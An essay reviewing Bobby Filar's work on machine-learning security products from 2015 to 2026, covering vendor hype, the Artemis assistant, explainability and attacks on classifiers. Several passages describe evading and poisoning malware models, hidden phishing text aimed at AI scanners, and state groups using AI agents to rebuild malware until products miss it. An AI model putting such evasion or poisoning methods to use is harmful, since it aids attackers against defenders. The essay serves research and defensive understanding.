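# Bobby Filar on machine learning hype, explainability and trust in security, 2015–2026

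## Machine learning and its marketing in security products, 2015–2019

Bobby Filar is a data scientist who has built machine learning for security companies since 2015. According to Filar's CV, he worked at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, from 2011 to 2015. He then joined Endgame, which sold software to protect companies' computers, and became its Director of Data Science. Elastic, a search and data-analysis company, acquired Endgame in October 2019, and Filar managed security data science there until 2022. That year he joined Sublime Security, an email security company, as Head of Data Science, and its *Bobby Filar* page now lists him as Head of AI.

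In talks, blog posts and interviews, Filar has argued that buyers should ask for evidence behind claims about AI, that models should give reasons for their verdicts, and that defenders should attack their own models before others do. He has done so while working for companies that sell products built on machine learning. His advice can first be compared with the products in the early years, when "machine learning" became a selling point for antivirus software.

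### From signatures to classifiers

Older antivirus software works by signature matching. Analysts study a piece of malware, pick out an identifying feature, such as a distinctive run of bytes, and add it to a list. The software checks each new file against that list. A good signature rarely flags a harmless file, but it protects only against malware that analysts have already studied, and an attacker can often evade it by changing the identifying bytes.

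Instead of using the list, a malware classifier scores a file as malicious or harmless. It is a machine learning model, so an algorithm derives its rules from examples instead of a person writing them. Endgame sold a static classifier, which reads a file without running it. Two of Filar's colleagues, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth (2018), released data on 1.1 million Windows programs in *EMBER*, with code for training a similar but unoptimised model.

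Anderson and Roth used VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many vendors' products, to label programs for training. They counted a program as malicious if more than 40 scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. Their code turned each file into 2,351 numbers, called features, which describe its size, its header fields, the system functions it imports, how random its bytes look, and other properties. An algorithm used 600,000 labelled files to build 100 small decision trees, each a set of if/then tests on the features. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and together the trees produce a score between 0 and 1.

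Someone then has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. With the cut-off at 0.871, the model caught about 93% of the malware in the test files and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. A looser cut-off raised detection to 98%, but it also raised the rate of false positives (alerts on harmless files) to as much as 1%. The test files dated from the last two months of 2017, so they were newer than the training files. But the labelled data excluded borderline files, which only a few scanners flag, and Anderson and Roth themselves called the dataset relatively easy.

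Because such a model weighs combinations of features instead of looking for one known pattern, it can flag malware that nobody has seen before. Vendors based their pitch for "next-generation antivirus" on that ability. Elastic's *Beyond The Math*, a post from Endgame's old blog that Elastic does not list under Filar's name, adds two practical advantages: vendors no longer need a large team of signature writers, and computers that are often offline depend less on constant updates.

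How useful the alerts are depends on how rare malware is. Take an invented example, an illustration and not one of Filar's. A company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, with a model that catches 99% of malware and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The model catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or about 1,000. The company's analysts face about 1,100 alerts, and the share that are real is

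99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Better detection barely helps, since a model that caught all 100 malicious files would still leave the share at 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about half. Even that rate can overwhelm a team if the software also scores events, such as logins and program launches. *Beyond The Math* gives the example of a system that observes a billion events a day, with one false positive in 10,000. If nearly all of those events are harmless, the system would produce about 100,000 false alerts a day.

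### Filar's questions for vendors

Filar argued against the hype on a CyberWire podcast, *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded while he was at Endgame and broadcast on 12 May 2018. Asked to define AI, he joked that marketing could not possibly have overstated it, then said that at its core AI is "really just kind of statistics and machine learning". He called next-generation antivirus "a big marketing term", but thought the products had been very successful. He said they needed huge numbers of correctly labelled samples, and that even a model that generalised well was still shaped by the data it had seen and could be attacked.

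The host then asked how a listener could avoid being fooled. Filar said a buyer should first ask where the vendor's data comes from and, if the vendor will not say, how many samples it has and how varied they are. The buyer should then ask what kind of model the vendor trains, and how often. Attacks change quickly, so a vendor should keep training on fresh data and drop old data. Otherwise the model becomes outdated, a problem practitioners call model drift.

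To show why variety matters, Filar described a vendor whose malware samples are all Russian and Chinese. If the harmless files in the collection are mostly in other languages, an algorithm that correctly minimises errors on this bad sample will treat Russian or Chinese text as a sign of malware. The first employee to download a harmless Russian or Chinese language pack, an add-on that changes the language of a program's menus, will probably set off an alert.

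The example was hypothetical, but Anderson and Roth had just encountered a similar case. Adobe had released a free malware classifier trained on about 100,000 malicious and 16,000 harmless files. Other researchers suspected that the harmless files came largely from Windows itself, so the model had learned to distinguish Windows files from all others. On the EMBER test files, it flagged 53% of the harmless programs as malicious and missed 8% of the malware. Anderson and Roth thought this result fitted the suspicion, though they could not say how much of the failure came from bias and how much from the model's age. One of Filar's questions would have exposed the weakness whichever was to blame. The case also suggests that the number of samples, which he fell back on asking for when vendors were secretive, is the least informative of the answers, because 116,000 files would have seemed like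 enough.

Endgame's own writers differed on retraining. *Beyond The Math* presented infrequent updates as an advantage of machine learning, while Filar warned of models that nobody retrains. Later measurements mostly support Filar's warning. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files from 2017 or earlier and graded them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching malware and penalises false alerts. The EMBER design ranked first overall. It scored 0.99 on test files from its own period and 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.99 and 0.52 on the same two sets, so a buyer who saw only the initial scores could not have told which detector would hold up better.

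Some of that drop may have other causes, because the later files came from a different collection and the best models' scores fluctuated between four-month periods rather than falling steadily. Over shorter spans, the classifiers in *EMBER2024* (2025), a successor dataset, still detected malware accurately among files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest training file. So a vendor can reasonably answer Filar's question if it retrains every few months, but not if it still ships a model from several years ago.

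The questions Filar recommended in 2018 cover what goes into a model but not its results. He did not tell listeners to ask for error rates measured on files that the vendor had not chosen, so a vendor could answer all his questions well and still sell a poor product.

### "Prove it!" and the 2019 Elastic post

Anderson, Endgame's technical director of data science, had asked for that a few months earlier. In *Prove it!* (2018), a post for Endgame, he predicted that customers would tire of hearing that a product was better "because it uses ML" and would want to see that it protected people. SecurityWeek's *It's Time For Machine Learning to Prove Its Own Hype* describes 2017 as the year machine learning became the industry's buzzword. It also notes that some next-generation vendors, among which it did not count Endgame, had been slow to accept independent tests.

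Anderson wanted buyers to compare products by detection rate and false positive rate together, and to use third-party tests where they could not run their own. He called "accuracy", the share of all verdicts that are right, "wholly inadequate". For example, a program that never flags anything would be right about 999,900 of the million files above, making it 99.99% accurate. The model that catches 99 of the 100 malicious files scores lower, at 99.9%, because of its false alerts.

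*Beyond The Math* makes the same complaint about vendors who advertise 99.99% detection and leave out the false positive rate. It also warns against labelling a file as harmless merely because no scanner on VirusTotal has flagged it, since the file may be advanced malware that the model will then learn to ignore. Anderson and Roth had used that rule to label the harmless files in their EMBER dataset, which was a research benchmark and not a product. Its labels still show how hard the advice is to follow at scale.

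Filar and Anderson wrote Elastic's November 2019 post *Machine learning for cybersecurity*, subtitled "only as effective as your implementation". Elastic lists it in both *Articles by Bobby Filar* and *Articles by Hyrum Anderson*, so its views belong to both. They defended machine learning as a way to automate repetitive work and find correlations that people miss, then discussed its drawbacks under the heading "No free security lunch".

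Two of those drawbacks go further than what Filar had said on the podcast. The first is that false positives are hard to fix. An analyst can edit a faulty rule, but developers can't edit a single verdict in a trained model and can only push the model towards the right answer with more training. Meanwhile, false alerts add to analysts' work, and some defenders respond by ignoring alerts or switching them off. The authors put a typical false positive rate at under 1 in 2,000, but in the example above, a rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean about 500 false alerts against 99 real ones. The second drawback is a sharper form of drift, because attackers change their behaviour on purpose to escape detection. Defenders must therefore collect new data, retrain and redeploy, which the authors conceded usually takes much longer than issuing a new signature.

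The post then presents MalwareScore, the classifier that Elastic had acquired with Endgame. Like EMBER, it used boosted decision trees, with separate models for Windows programs, Office documents with macros, and macOS programs. The models took up only about 5 megabytes and ran as one layer of protection alongside rules about behaviour. Filar and Anderson wrote that the range of the training data and the quality of the labels mattered as much as the choice of features and model.

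The post only partly answers Filar's own questions from 2018. It gives the quantity of data, more than 150 million files for recent Windows models, names the type of model and lists the kinds of features. It does not say where the files came from, what mix of software they covered or how often Elastic retrained, and it gives no detection rate for MalwareScore. It invites readers to try MalwareScore on VirusTotal, which lets them check single files but does not yield an error rate.

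### Artemis, the product Filar had to sell

Filar's best-known product from these years was Artemis, an assistant that let security analysts question their company's computers in plain English. Shortly before, he had been unenthusiastic about such programs. In 2016 he gave a talk called *Bot or Not? The Illusion of Intelligence* at PyData, a conference for data scientists. He wrote in the abstract that most chatbots were "simple template-based implementations" and not very powerful examples of AI. In the talk he demonstrated MalBot, a chatbot that took in a piece of malware and answered questions about what the malware could do.

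Endgame launched Artemis on 20 January 2017 with a press release, *AI-powered chatbot bolsters security analysts to accelerate attack detection and response*, which said it was "dramatically reducing the time to detect compromise". The launch post, *Artemis*, which Elastic lists under Filar's name, introduced "a first-of-its-kind intelligent assistant for cyber defense operations". In June, Endgame promised that users "of any skill level" would receive "definitive answers".

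The mechanism was more modest, and Filar explained it openly in Elastic's *Ask me anything*. Suppose an analyst types "search processes for calc.exe".

1. The software splits the sentence into words.
2. A model picks out the entities, the specific things that the request is about, and tags "calc.exe" as a file name.
3. The software replaces the file name with a general label. It can then treat requests about any file alike, which keeps the vocabulary small.
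4. A second model, trained on sentences that people had sorted by hand, predicts the intent, here a search of running processes.
5. The software checks whether it has every detail that this kind of search needs, and asks the analyst for whatever is missing.
6. It sends the query to the computers concerned, which search their own data and return only the matches.

This is supervised learning plus a form to fill in. It suited the job because words have few meanings in a narrow field. For example, "process" always meant a running program.

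*Ask Me Anything* (Filar, Seymour and Park, 2017), a paper for the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), described how Endgame designed Artemis and how users responded to it. Researchers interviewed and watched four groups, from a veteran security team to a training team with ten newcomers. Analysts kept two or three browser tabs open to carry data between screens, and many did not know what the product's features did. After Endgame added Artemis, users said it took little time to learn. Junior analysts liked building a complex query one step at a time. Several senior analysts distrusted a "chat" interface at first but later used it as a kind of command line. The experts still preferred to write scripts for bulk jobs, such as searching for hundreds of file fingerprints.

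These findings are believable, and the senior analysts' doubts count in the paper's favour, but they are opinions that users gave to the product's maker. Filar and colleagues reported no error rate for the language models, no timings and no comparison with the old interface, so the paper does not support the claim about detection time. The phrase "definitive answers" also fits poorly with their worry that the software might mistake a request to search for a process for an order to kill one, which they guarded against with restricted training vocabulary and a confirmation step. They also cited a 2016 security assistant built on IBM's Watson software, which weakens the claim that Artemis was "first-of-its-kind". The Watson assistant analysed unstructured security data, so Artemis may well have been the first assistant to query a company's own machines, but that is a narrower claim than the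 one Endgame advertised.

More than two years after the launch, Endgame voluntarily described a weakness in Artemis in Elastic's *Going “Deep” With Artemis 3.0*. The company had trained the software on Windows, where program files have an extension such as ".exe". When customers began to query Linux machines, Artemis struggled with a request about "apache". Any analyst would recognise this as a program, but without an extension it could as easily have been a user name. As in the language-pack problem, the training data had come from too narrow a sample, this time in Filar's own product. Endgame replaced the component that recognised entities with a neural network that performed better and took up a fiftieth of the space.

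## Attacks on machine learning and attacks that use it, 2016–2026

Artemis failed on Linux without being attacked, because its training data was too narrow. Attackers can look for such gaps deliberately. Filar has studied this problem since at least 2016 and often discusses it alongside attackers' use of AI as a tool. The evidence for each problem is different. A criminal can fool a malware classifier by hand, or use AI to write phishing emails without attacking a defender's model. The problems overlap when an attacker uses AI to learn what a classifier will miss, as in Filar's own experiments.

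### DeepDGA

Malware on an infected computer usually needs to contact its operator. Defenders would block a single fixed web address, so many malware families generate hundreds or thousands of domain names a day from a starting number that the operator also knows. The operator only has to register one of them, while defenders have to block them all or learn to recognise them. They are often easy to recognise because many are strings of random letters.

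Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, tried to make the names harder to spot. They trained two neural networks in turn to beat each other. One generated domain names, and the other tried to tell them from the names of popular websites. After three rounds, they tested the generated names on a separate detector of a different design, which used features such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. When they trained this detector on names from DeepDGA and ten ordinary generators, it caught 48% of the DeepDGA names and at least 85% of those from each of the other generators. A version trained to recognise DeepDGA alone caught about 93% of its names.

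The researchers then tested adversarial training, which means also training a model on inputs that fooled it so that it catches similar ones. They hid one malware family at a time from the detector, trained it on the other nine with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names, and measured how many of the hidden family's names it caught at a false positive rate of 1%. They reported that the average rose from 68% to 70% with the DeepDGA names. The paper's results for the ten families average 82% and 83%, so its reported averages look wrong, but the gain is small either way. Detection improved by four points for three families and fell slightly for two.

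### Malware evasion as a game

Filar's next study of this kind, written with four others, attacked a static malware classifier for Windows programs. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each round starts with a malicious file that the classifier catches.

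1. **State.** The learner receives a list of the file's features, much like those in EMBER.
2. **Action.** It picks one change from a fixed menu. The changes are meant to leave the malware working.
3. **Verdict.** The classifier labels the changed file malicious or harmless. It gives no score, so the learner cannot tell whether it came close.
4. **Reward.** A "harmless" verdict earns 10 points and ends the round. A "malicious" verdict earns nothing, and the learner tries another change, up to a limit of ten.

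On the CyberWire podcast, Filar compared an attacker looking for a way past security software to a student trying to get into a bar. The student is refused when wearing a hat, and again with a beard, but gets in with a fake ID and so learns where the hole in the process is. Unlike the student, whom the bouncer may remember, an attacker with a copy of the software can practise on it in private. Filar said separately that an attacker who has only one chance at a real target can make all the failed attempts beforehand.

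The target was a research model that caught about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers trained a separate learner on each of four malware collections and tested it on 200 files it had not seen. They counted only files the model had caught before the changes. As a baseline, they also applied random changes from the same menu.

| Malware | Evasion rate, trained learner | Evasion rate, random changes |
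|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware from VirusShare, a public collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a malware family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a type of adware | 19% | 18% |

The learner hardly beat random changes. One percentage point is about two files here, and even the ransomware gap could easily be luck. However, the learner usually needed fewer changes to succeed. When the researchers uploaded the altered files to VirusTotal, random changes again did about as well. A median of 54 of the 65 scanners flagged the original VirusShare files, compared with 26 for the learner's versions and 16 for the random ones. The researchers pointed out that VirusTotal does not run vendors' full products. Still, the study is stronger evidence that static detection was fragile than that AI was good at breaking it.

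The evasion rates may also overstate or understate what a real attacker could achieve. The learner saw the same kinds of features as the classifier, which the researchers expected to make its task easier than a real attacker's. They also ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine and found that only eight worked, so some of the counted evasions were broken, harmless files. However, earlier attacks had fooled classifiers of PDF malware every time, using methods that checked whether each altered file still behaved as before, so 24% is not an upper limit on an attacker's success.

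The study gives adversarial training only weak support. The researchers added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the classifier's 100,000 training files and retrained it. The learner's success rate on ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, or by about eight files. But this learner had trained against the old classifier, and a determined attacker would train against the new one. The researchers also noted that the software they used to alter files left recognisable traces, so the retrained classifier may partly have learned to spot that software instead of malware. They strongly cautioned others to check for this.

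Filar nevertheless treats such attacks as ordinary product testing. On the podcast, he said vendors should "eat our own dog food" by attacking the model as they would any other security tool, retraining it on whatever got through, and repeating the process. He put this in the same routine as retraining against model drift. The 2018 results support the testing more strongly than the retraining, because even random changes exposed weaknesses with little effort, while fixing those weaknesses proved much harder. IT Brew reports that phishing emails now carry hidden text aimed at AI scanners, so this kind of testing is also relevant to Filar's current field.

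### The Malicious Use report

In February 2018, a month after the malware study, Filar appeared among the 26 authors of a much broader work. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered how criminals, states and others might use AI over roughly the next five years. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in 2017 and covered three domains:

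- **Digital security:** attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking and personalised phishing.
- **Physical security:** attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones or by making a self-driving car crash.
- **Political security:** surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

Filar said that he and Anderson joined to contribute to the digital part. Its main argument was economic. Attackers had to choose between cheap attacks on many people, which rarely work, and careful attacks on a few, which take skilled labour. If AI could do that labour, they would no longer have to choose.

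Some of the evidence in Brundage and colleagues' report came from Endgame, and they made it sound stronger than it was. They described DeepDGA's names as indistinguishable from real ones "by human and machine observers". The DeepDGA paper describes no test on people, and a detector trained for the purpose caught about 13 in every 14 names. Brundage and colleagues also cited the malware game without mentioning that random changes did almost as well.

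The paper recommended that AI researchers borrow practices from computer security, especially red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. It also raised the question of whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting flaws confidentially. Filar was more confident on the podcast. He recalled that the researchers on physical and political threats had asked the security specialists about vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time for a fix. He called it "reasonably effective" and thought it gave the AI field an imperfect roadmap.

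Disclosure works best when the vendor can fix the flaw, but the retraining experiment suggests that retraining may reduce a model's weaknesses without removing them. Openness is also harder to judge when the research itself is a tool for attack. Filar wanted researchers to be more open about their work, and Endgame had published the code for its malware game so that others could test their own models. But the report he co-wrote raised the question of whether research on fooling machine learning should go through a risk assessment before publication.

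### The ZeroFOX experiment

To show how cheap an AI-assisted attack could be, Filar told the podcast about two researchers at ZeroFOX, a company that analyses social media for security threats. They had built software that read people's tweets and wrote each person a tailored message with a link. He recalled that effectiveness rose from "five to ten percent" to "sixty to seventy percent".

Seymour and Tully's own paper, *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, reported a success rate of between 30% and 66% in tests on 90 users. Filar gave only a figure close to the top of that range. His baseline was more accurate, as Seymour and Tully cited 5–14% for bulk phishing. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018) collected similar figures, from about 7% to 14%, although they measure different things, from clicking a link to typing in a password.

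Filar also left out a more important comparison. Seymour and Tully cited a 45% success rate for phishing messages that people had tailored by hand, which is in the middle of their software's range. The software had therefore roughly matched careful human work. Even this is uncertain, because the software picked out users who seemed likely to respond or especially valuable, and the researchers did not send ordinary phishing messages to a similar group. But Filar's argument was about cost, and it holds even if the software only matches human work. If software can do in seconds what takes a person hours of research, an attacker can send tailored messages to thousands of people.

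### What Filar expected, and when it happened

Filar told the podcast in May 2018 that there had been "no outright uses" of AI in cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues likewise knew of no documented case, though they warned that investigators might not be able to tell AI from ordinary automation. Filar thought attackers would keep to cheap methods as long as they worked. He expected that as machine learning improved defences, attackers would need to become more sophisticated and would turn to the same tools. In 12 to 24 months, he said, "we may start seeing" malware that AI had altered to get past antivirus software, depending on whether attackers thought it worth the effort.

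That window closed in May 2020. The public evidence of AI-enabled malware in real attacks came about five years later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that in the previous year attackers had gone from using AI to work faster to deploying malware that called on AI while it ran. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, and Filar had hedged his estimate, but he was still much too early, though less so than the 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference who had expected attacks using AI within a year.

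In the best-known case of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. Claude's output included passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its findings. The group relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools and used AI to save labour. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that better antivirus models had forced the group to use AI, so the case did not follow the path Filar had described.

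A much closer match appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a Russian espionage group that used AI agents (language models that use tools and take several steps towards a task) to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This put into practice the bouncer game Filar had described eight years earlier. Endgame had used a learner built for the purpose, but the group needed only a general model that anyone can rent.

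Both accounts come from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models and also sells AI for defence, but Google's evidence is consistent with them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first case in which its analysts believed that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred this from the code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The attack let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google may have stopped it before the criminals could use it widely.

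### Cheap methods and AI

Filar was right that attackers would keep using easy methods. He was less right to treat AI as something they would turn to once those methods failed, because AI has mostly made those methods easier. Google's analysts found that attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal group that broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Stealing data through a supplier is an old technique, but AI agents did nearly all the work in this case.

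The broadest count, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 67% had used AI to help develop malware and 65% to disguise files or information, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though some of that rise may reflect better detection. These are not percentages of all attackers, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Still, they show that by 2026 many attackers were using AI to get past defences, the purpose Filar had singled out.

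Filar's economic reasoning has held up better than his predicted dates. In 2018 he pointed to free courses, ready-made models and dozen-line programs as signs that the cost of using machine learning was falling, and it has fallen much further since. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially restricted because of its hacking ability. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The model's practical advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply at organisations with access to it, but so did spending on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false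 alarms.

These results measure what a model can do, and Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Mythos in the cases it reported in September. Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix their own flaws, which resembles the practice Filar had recommended to AI researchers. Their head start over attackers may be short. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be kept from attackers.

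## Explaining verdicts to analysts, 2018–2026

Attacking a model shows its makers where it tends to fail, but an analyst who receives an alert needs to know whether that alert is right. On the CyberWire podcast in May 2018, Filar said people should be able to understand why a model does what it does, and gave "why did you call this binary bad?" as an example of what they would ask. (A binary is a compiled program.) He was asking for explainability, a system's ability to give people usable reasons for its verdicts. He expected researchers, and security vendors in particular, to take it more seriously over the next 12 to 18 months.

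An explanation that helps with one job may be useless for another. When a classifier flags a program on a laptop, the analyst first has to decide whether the alert is real. If it is, someone has to repair the damage, and the repair depends on what the program does, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files. If the alert is false, the vendor needs to know what misled the model in order to correct it.

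### Dividing a malware score among features

Endgame tried to answer Filar's question for the EMBER malware model. Elastic's *Opening the machine learning black box with model interpretability*, an unsigned post from the old Endgame blog, describes Endgame's use of feature attribution, which divides a model's score among the input properties that produced it.

Endgame chose a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It starts from a baseline, the score the model would give without information about the file. Each feature then receives a positive or negative value, and the values add up to the difference between the baseline and the file's actual score. To find a feature's value, the software works out how much the score changes when the model learns that feature, averaged over every order in which it could learn them all. (With thousands of features, the software needs shortcuts.)

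Take an invented model with only two features: the system functions a program imports, and how random its bytes look.

| What the model knows about the file | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.50 |
| Imports only | 0.60 |
| Randomness only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.85 |

The imports add 0.10 if the model learns them first and 0.30 if it learns them second, so their SHAP value is 0.20. Randomness adds 0.05 or 0.25, which averages 0.15. Together they account for the whole score:

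0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85.

Removing the imports would lower the score by 0.30, more than their value of 0.20, because the two features together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The values therefore can't be used to predict how the score would change if one feature were missing.

Endgame decided that a chart of all 2,351 EMBER features would be too cluttered to read. It added up the values within eight groups, such as imports, text strings and header information, and showed how far each group pushed the score towards "malicious" or "harmless". A separate list gave the five features that mattered most for the file. The totals show an analyst where to look, but they can hide strong features that cancel out because they push the score in opposite directions.

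Endgame admitted that the explanations gave analysts less than they would want. For one file, the software could trace an important feature to the program's exports, the functions it offers to other programs, but could not identify which export was responsible. Across the whole dataset, the most important feature was the machine type, a header field that specifies the kind of processor a program needs. Its importance may reflect how someone collected the training files, which could be a useful warning to a developer, but an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about what a program does.

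### TreeHuggr and the risk of explaining too much

Filar also examined the same model from an attacker's perspective. In August 2019 he presented an algorithm called TreeHuggr at ScAINet, a USENIX conference on security and AI. Many attacks on neural networks calculate which small change to the input will move the score most. That calculation does not work on decision trees, because their scores jump at each if/then test instead of changing smoothly. The attack in the 2018 evasion study had avoided this problem by trying changes and observing the verdict.

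TreeHuggr examined the tests themselves. According to the abstract in USENIX's *ScAINet '19 Conference Program* (2019), it looked for regions where the model had too little evidence for a label, or conflicting evidence. Suppose one combination of test results matched only six training files, three of them malicious. A verdict on a new file with the same results would be easy for an attacker to overturn and hard for the vendor to justify. Filar therefore hoped that one analysis would show both a model's blind spots and how it reached its verdicts. He demonstrated TreeHuggr on EMBER, but the programme has only the abstract, which gives no results.

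Attackers can use explanations too. In October 2019, three FireEye researchers showed how to plant a hidden weakness in a malware classifier at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for security. CAMLIS's *Program for Friday, October 25th* (2019) describes how they used SHAP values to choose a pattern of features, then added it to a small share of the training files so that the model would link it to the wrong label. They reported high evasion rates on EMBER.

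### ProblemChild

Explaining a file's score does not help when the attack needs no malicious file. Attackers often use programs that come with Windows, a practice called living off the land. Each program looks normal alone, but it is suspicious if, say, Microsoft Word launches PowerShell, a tool for running commands. Filar and David French, a colleague at Endgame, presented a system for finding such pairs at the same CAMLIS meeting. Filar and French (2020), in *ProblemChild*, gave the full method:

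1. The software records each time one program (the parent) launches another (the child).
2. A classifier gives the pair a score from 0 to 1. It uses boosted trees and considers features such as the programs' names, the text of the command, the child's privileges and how long it ran.
3. Another algorithm uses these scores to group connected launches into chains.
4. The software calculates how often this parent launches this child in the organisation concerned, P(child | parent) = P(child, parent) / P(parent), and ranks the result against other pairs to get a prevalence.
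5. It multiplies the classifier's score by (1 − prevalence), with prevalence as a fraction. If the highest result in a chain reaches a threshold, the chain goes to an analyst, with the worst chains first.

For example, if Word launching PowerShell scores 0.9 and has a prevalence of 0.05, the result is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.86. An administrator's update tool that launches PowerShell every day might score 0.8 with a prevalence of 0.98, for a result of 0.016. Filar and French set the threshold at 0.38 to keep the false positive rate below 3%. The multiplication removes a lot of noise, but it would also hide an attacker who used the update tool.

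The researchers trained the classifier on three days of Endgame's own activity, simulated attacks and real malware. They then replayed a 2018 exercise in which MITRE, a research organisation, had imitated a Chinese espionage group called APT3. ProblemChild reduced about 50,000 launches to 40 chains of roughly four to six events each. One chain linked five steps in which the attacker looked up the current user, network settings, running programs, services and system details. An analyst can follow and check such a chain, so it explains a verdict much better than the number of an important feature does.

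The reduction does not measure accuracy, because Filar and French lacked complete labels for the exercise and could not give the share of the 40 chains that were malicious or the share of the attack they had caught. They also acknowledged that the test machines had few ordinary users and that the attack was unrealistically loud. ProblemChild completely missed techniques such as creating an account and using Remote Desktop, where launching a program was not the main sign. The paper contains no comparison with the vendors that took part in MITRE's exercise, although one was promised in the CAMLIS abstract.

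### The 2018 forecast and what practitioners wanted

By November 2019, when Filar's 12 to 18 months ended, researchers at security companies had taken up the subject, as he expected. Other CAMLIS talks on the day of the ProblemChild talk covered a model from Sophos that attached readable tags such as "downloader" to malware, heatmaps from Novetta that marked suspicious parts of a program's code, and work from Intel on checking which actions a ransomware detector relied on.

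Products seem to have changed more slowly. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. They included analysts, engineers, developers, researchers and managers. Only three mentioned having seen a tool highlight the features behind a verdict, and seven had seen a confidence score. One manager compared a machine learning alert to a car's "check engine light" because it signals a problem that somebody then has to spend time identifying.

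The researchers asked the 18 practitioners whether they would find each of four described kinds of explanation helpful: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address concerned. Between 14 and 16 initially welcomed each kind. Ten spoke of using explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine of using them to understand the attack. Most technical work had addressed checking the model, but practitioners also wanted to know who was attacking, what had happened before and what to block.

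Several participants doubted that explanations would save time, because they would investigate an alert anyway. Others worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Participants did not find hand-written rules reliably easier to understand either, and one manager described analysts hunting for whoever wrote a rule to ask what it meant. Most awkwardly for Filar, practitioners still treated correct verdicts as a key condition for adopting a tool, and many would drop one that raised too many false alarms. Mink and colleagues did not try to generalise from their 18 participants, who judged described examples instead of using explanations on live alerts.

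### From top signals to written reports

At Sublime, Filar used model inputs that analysts could read as reasons for a verdict. Filar announced the classifier, which is for suspicious emails, in *Sublime Attack Score* in June 2024. It uses boosted trees and hundreds of signals, each a yes/no fact about the message, its links, its attachments or the sender's past behaviour. The software follows the model's path through the trees, collects the signals that contributed and describes the top ones in plain language beside the verdict. This avoids the problem at Endgame, where nobody could name one of the important features. Filar wrote that security teams should use machine learning "only if it can be done in an interpretable and transparent manner".

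Sublime now recommends sending Attack Score's unclear cases to its Autonomous Security Analyst (ASA), an AI agent released in 2025. ASA starts with the raw email and chooses tools as it goes. It can open attachments, follow links, look up the sender's history and examine screenshots. According to Sublime Security's *How ASA thinks*, users can open a report with the verdict and the reasoning behind it. In *How Sublime's AI agents are secure by design*, Filar wrote in April 2026 that the report cites the evidence from each tool and that, if the agent's reasoning goes wrong, "the explanation makes the problem visible". Sublime Security links this to trust more directly in an unsigned guide: "If you can see the logic, you can trust the result."

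In June 2026 Filar and Aryan Luthra, a machine learning researcher at Sublime, published a post about how the company audits its AI. In a list of areas for improvement, they wrote, "Currently, we do not rank detection signals for verdicts". Sublime therefore could not name a particular signal as the reason for calling a message malicious. They said ranking had been a lower priority because Sublime designed its detection engine to gather as many signals as possible rather than stop once it had enough. Yet they ended the post by saying of an ASA report, "You can see exactly why Sublime came to that verdict".

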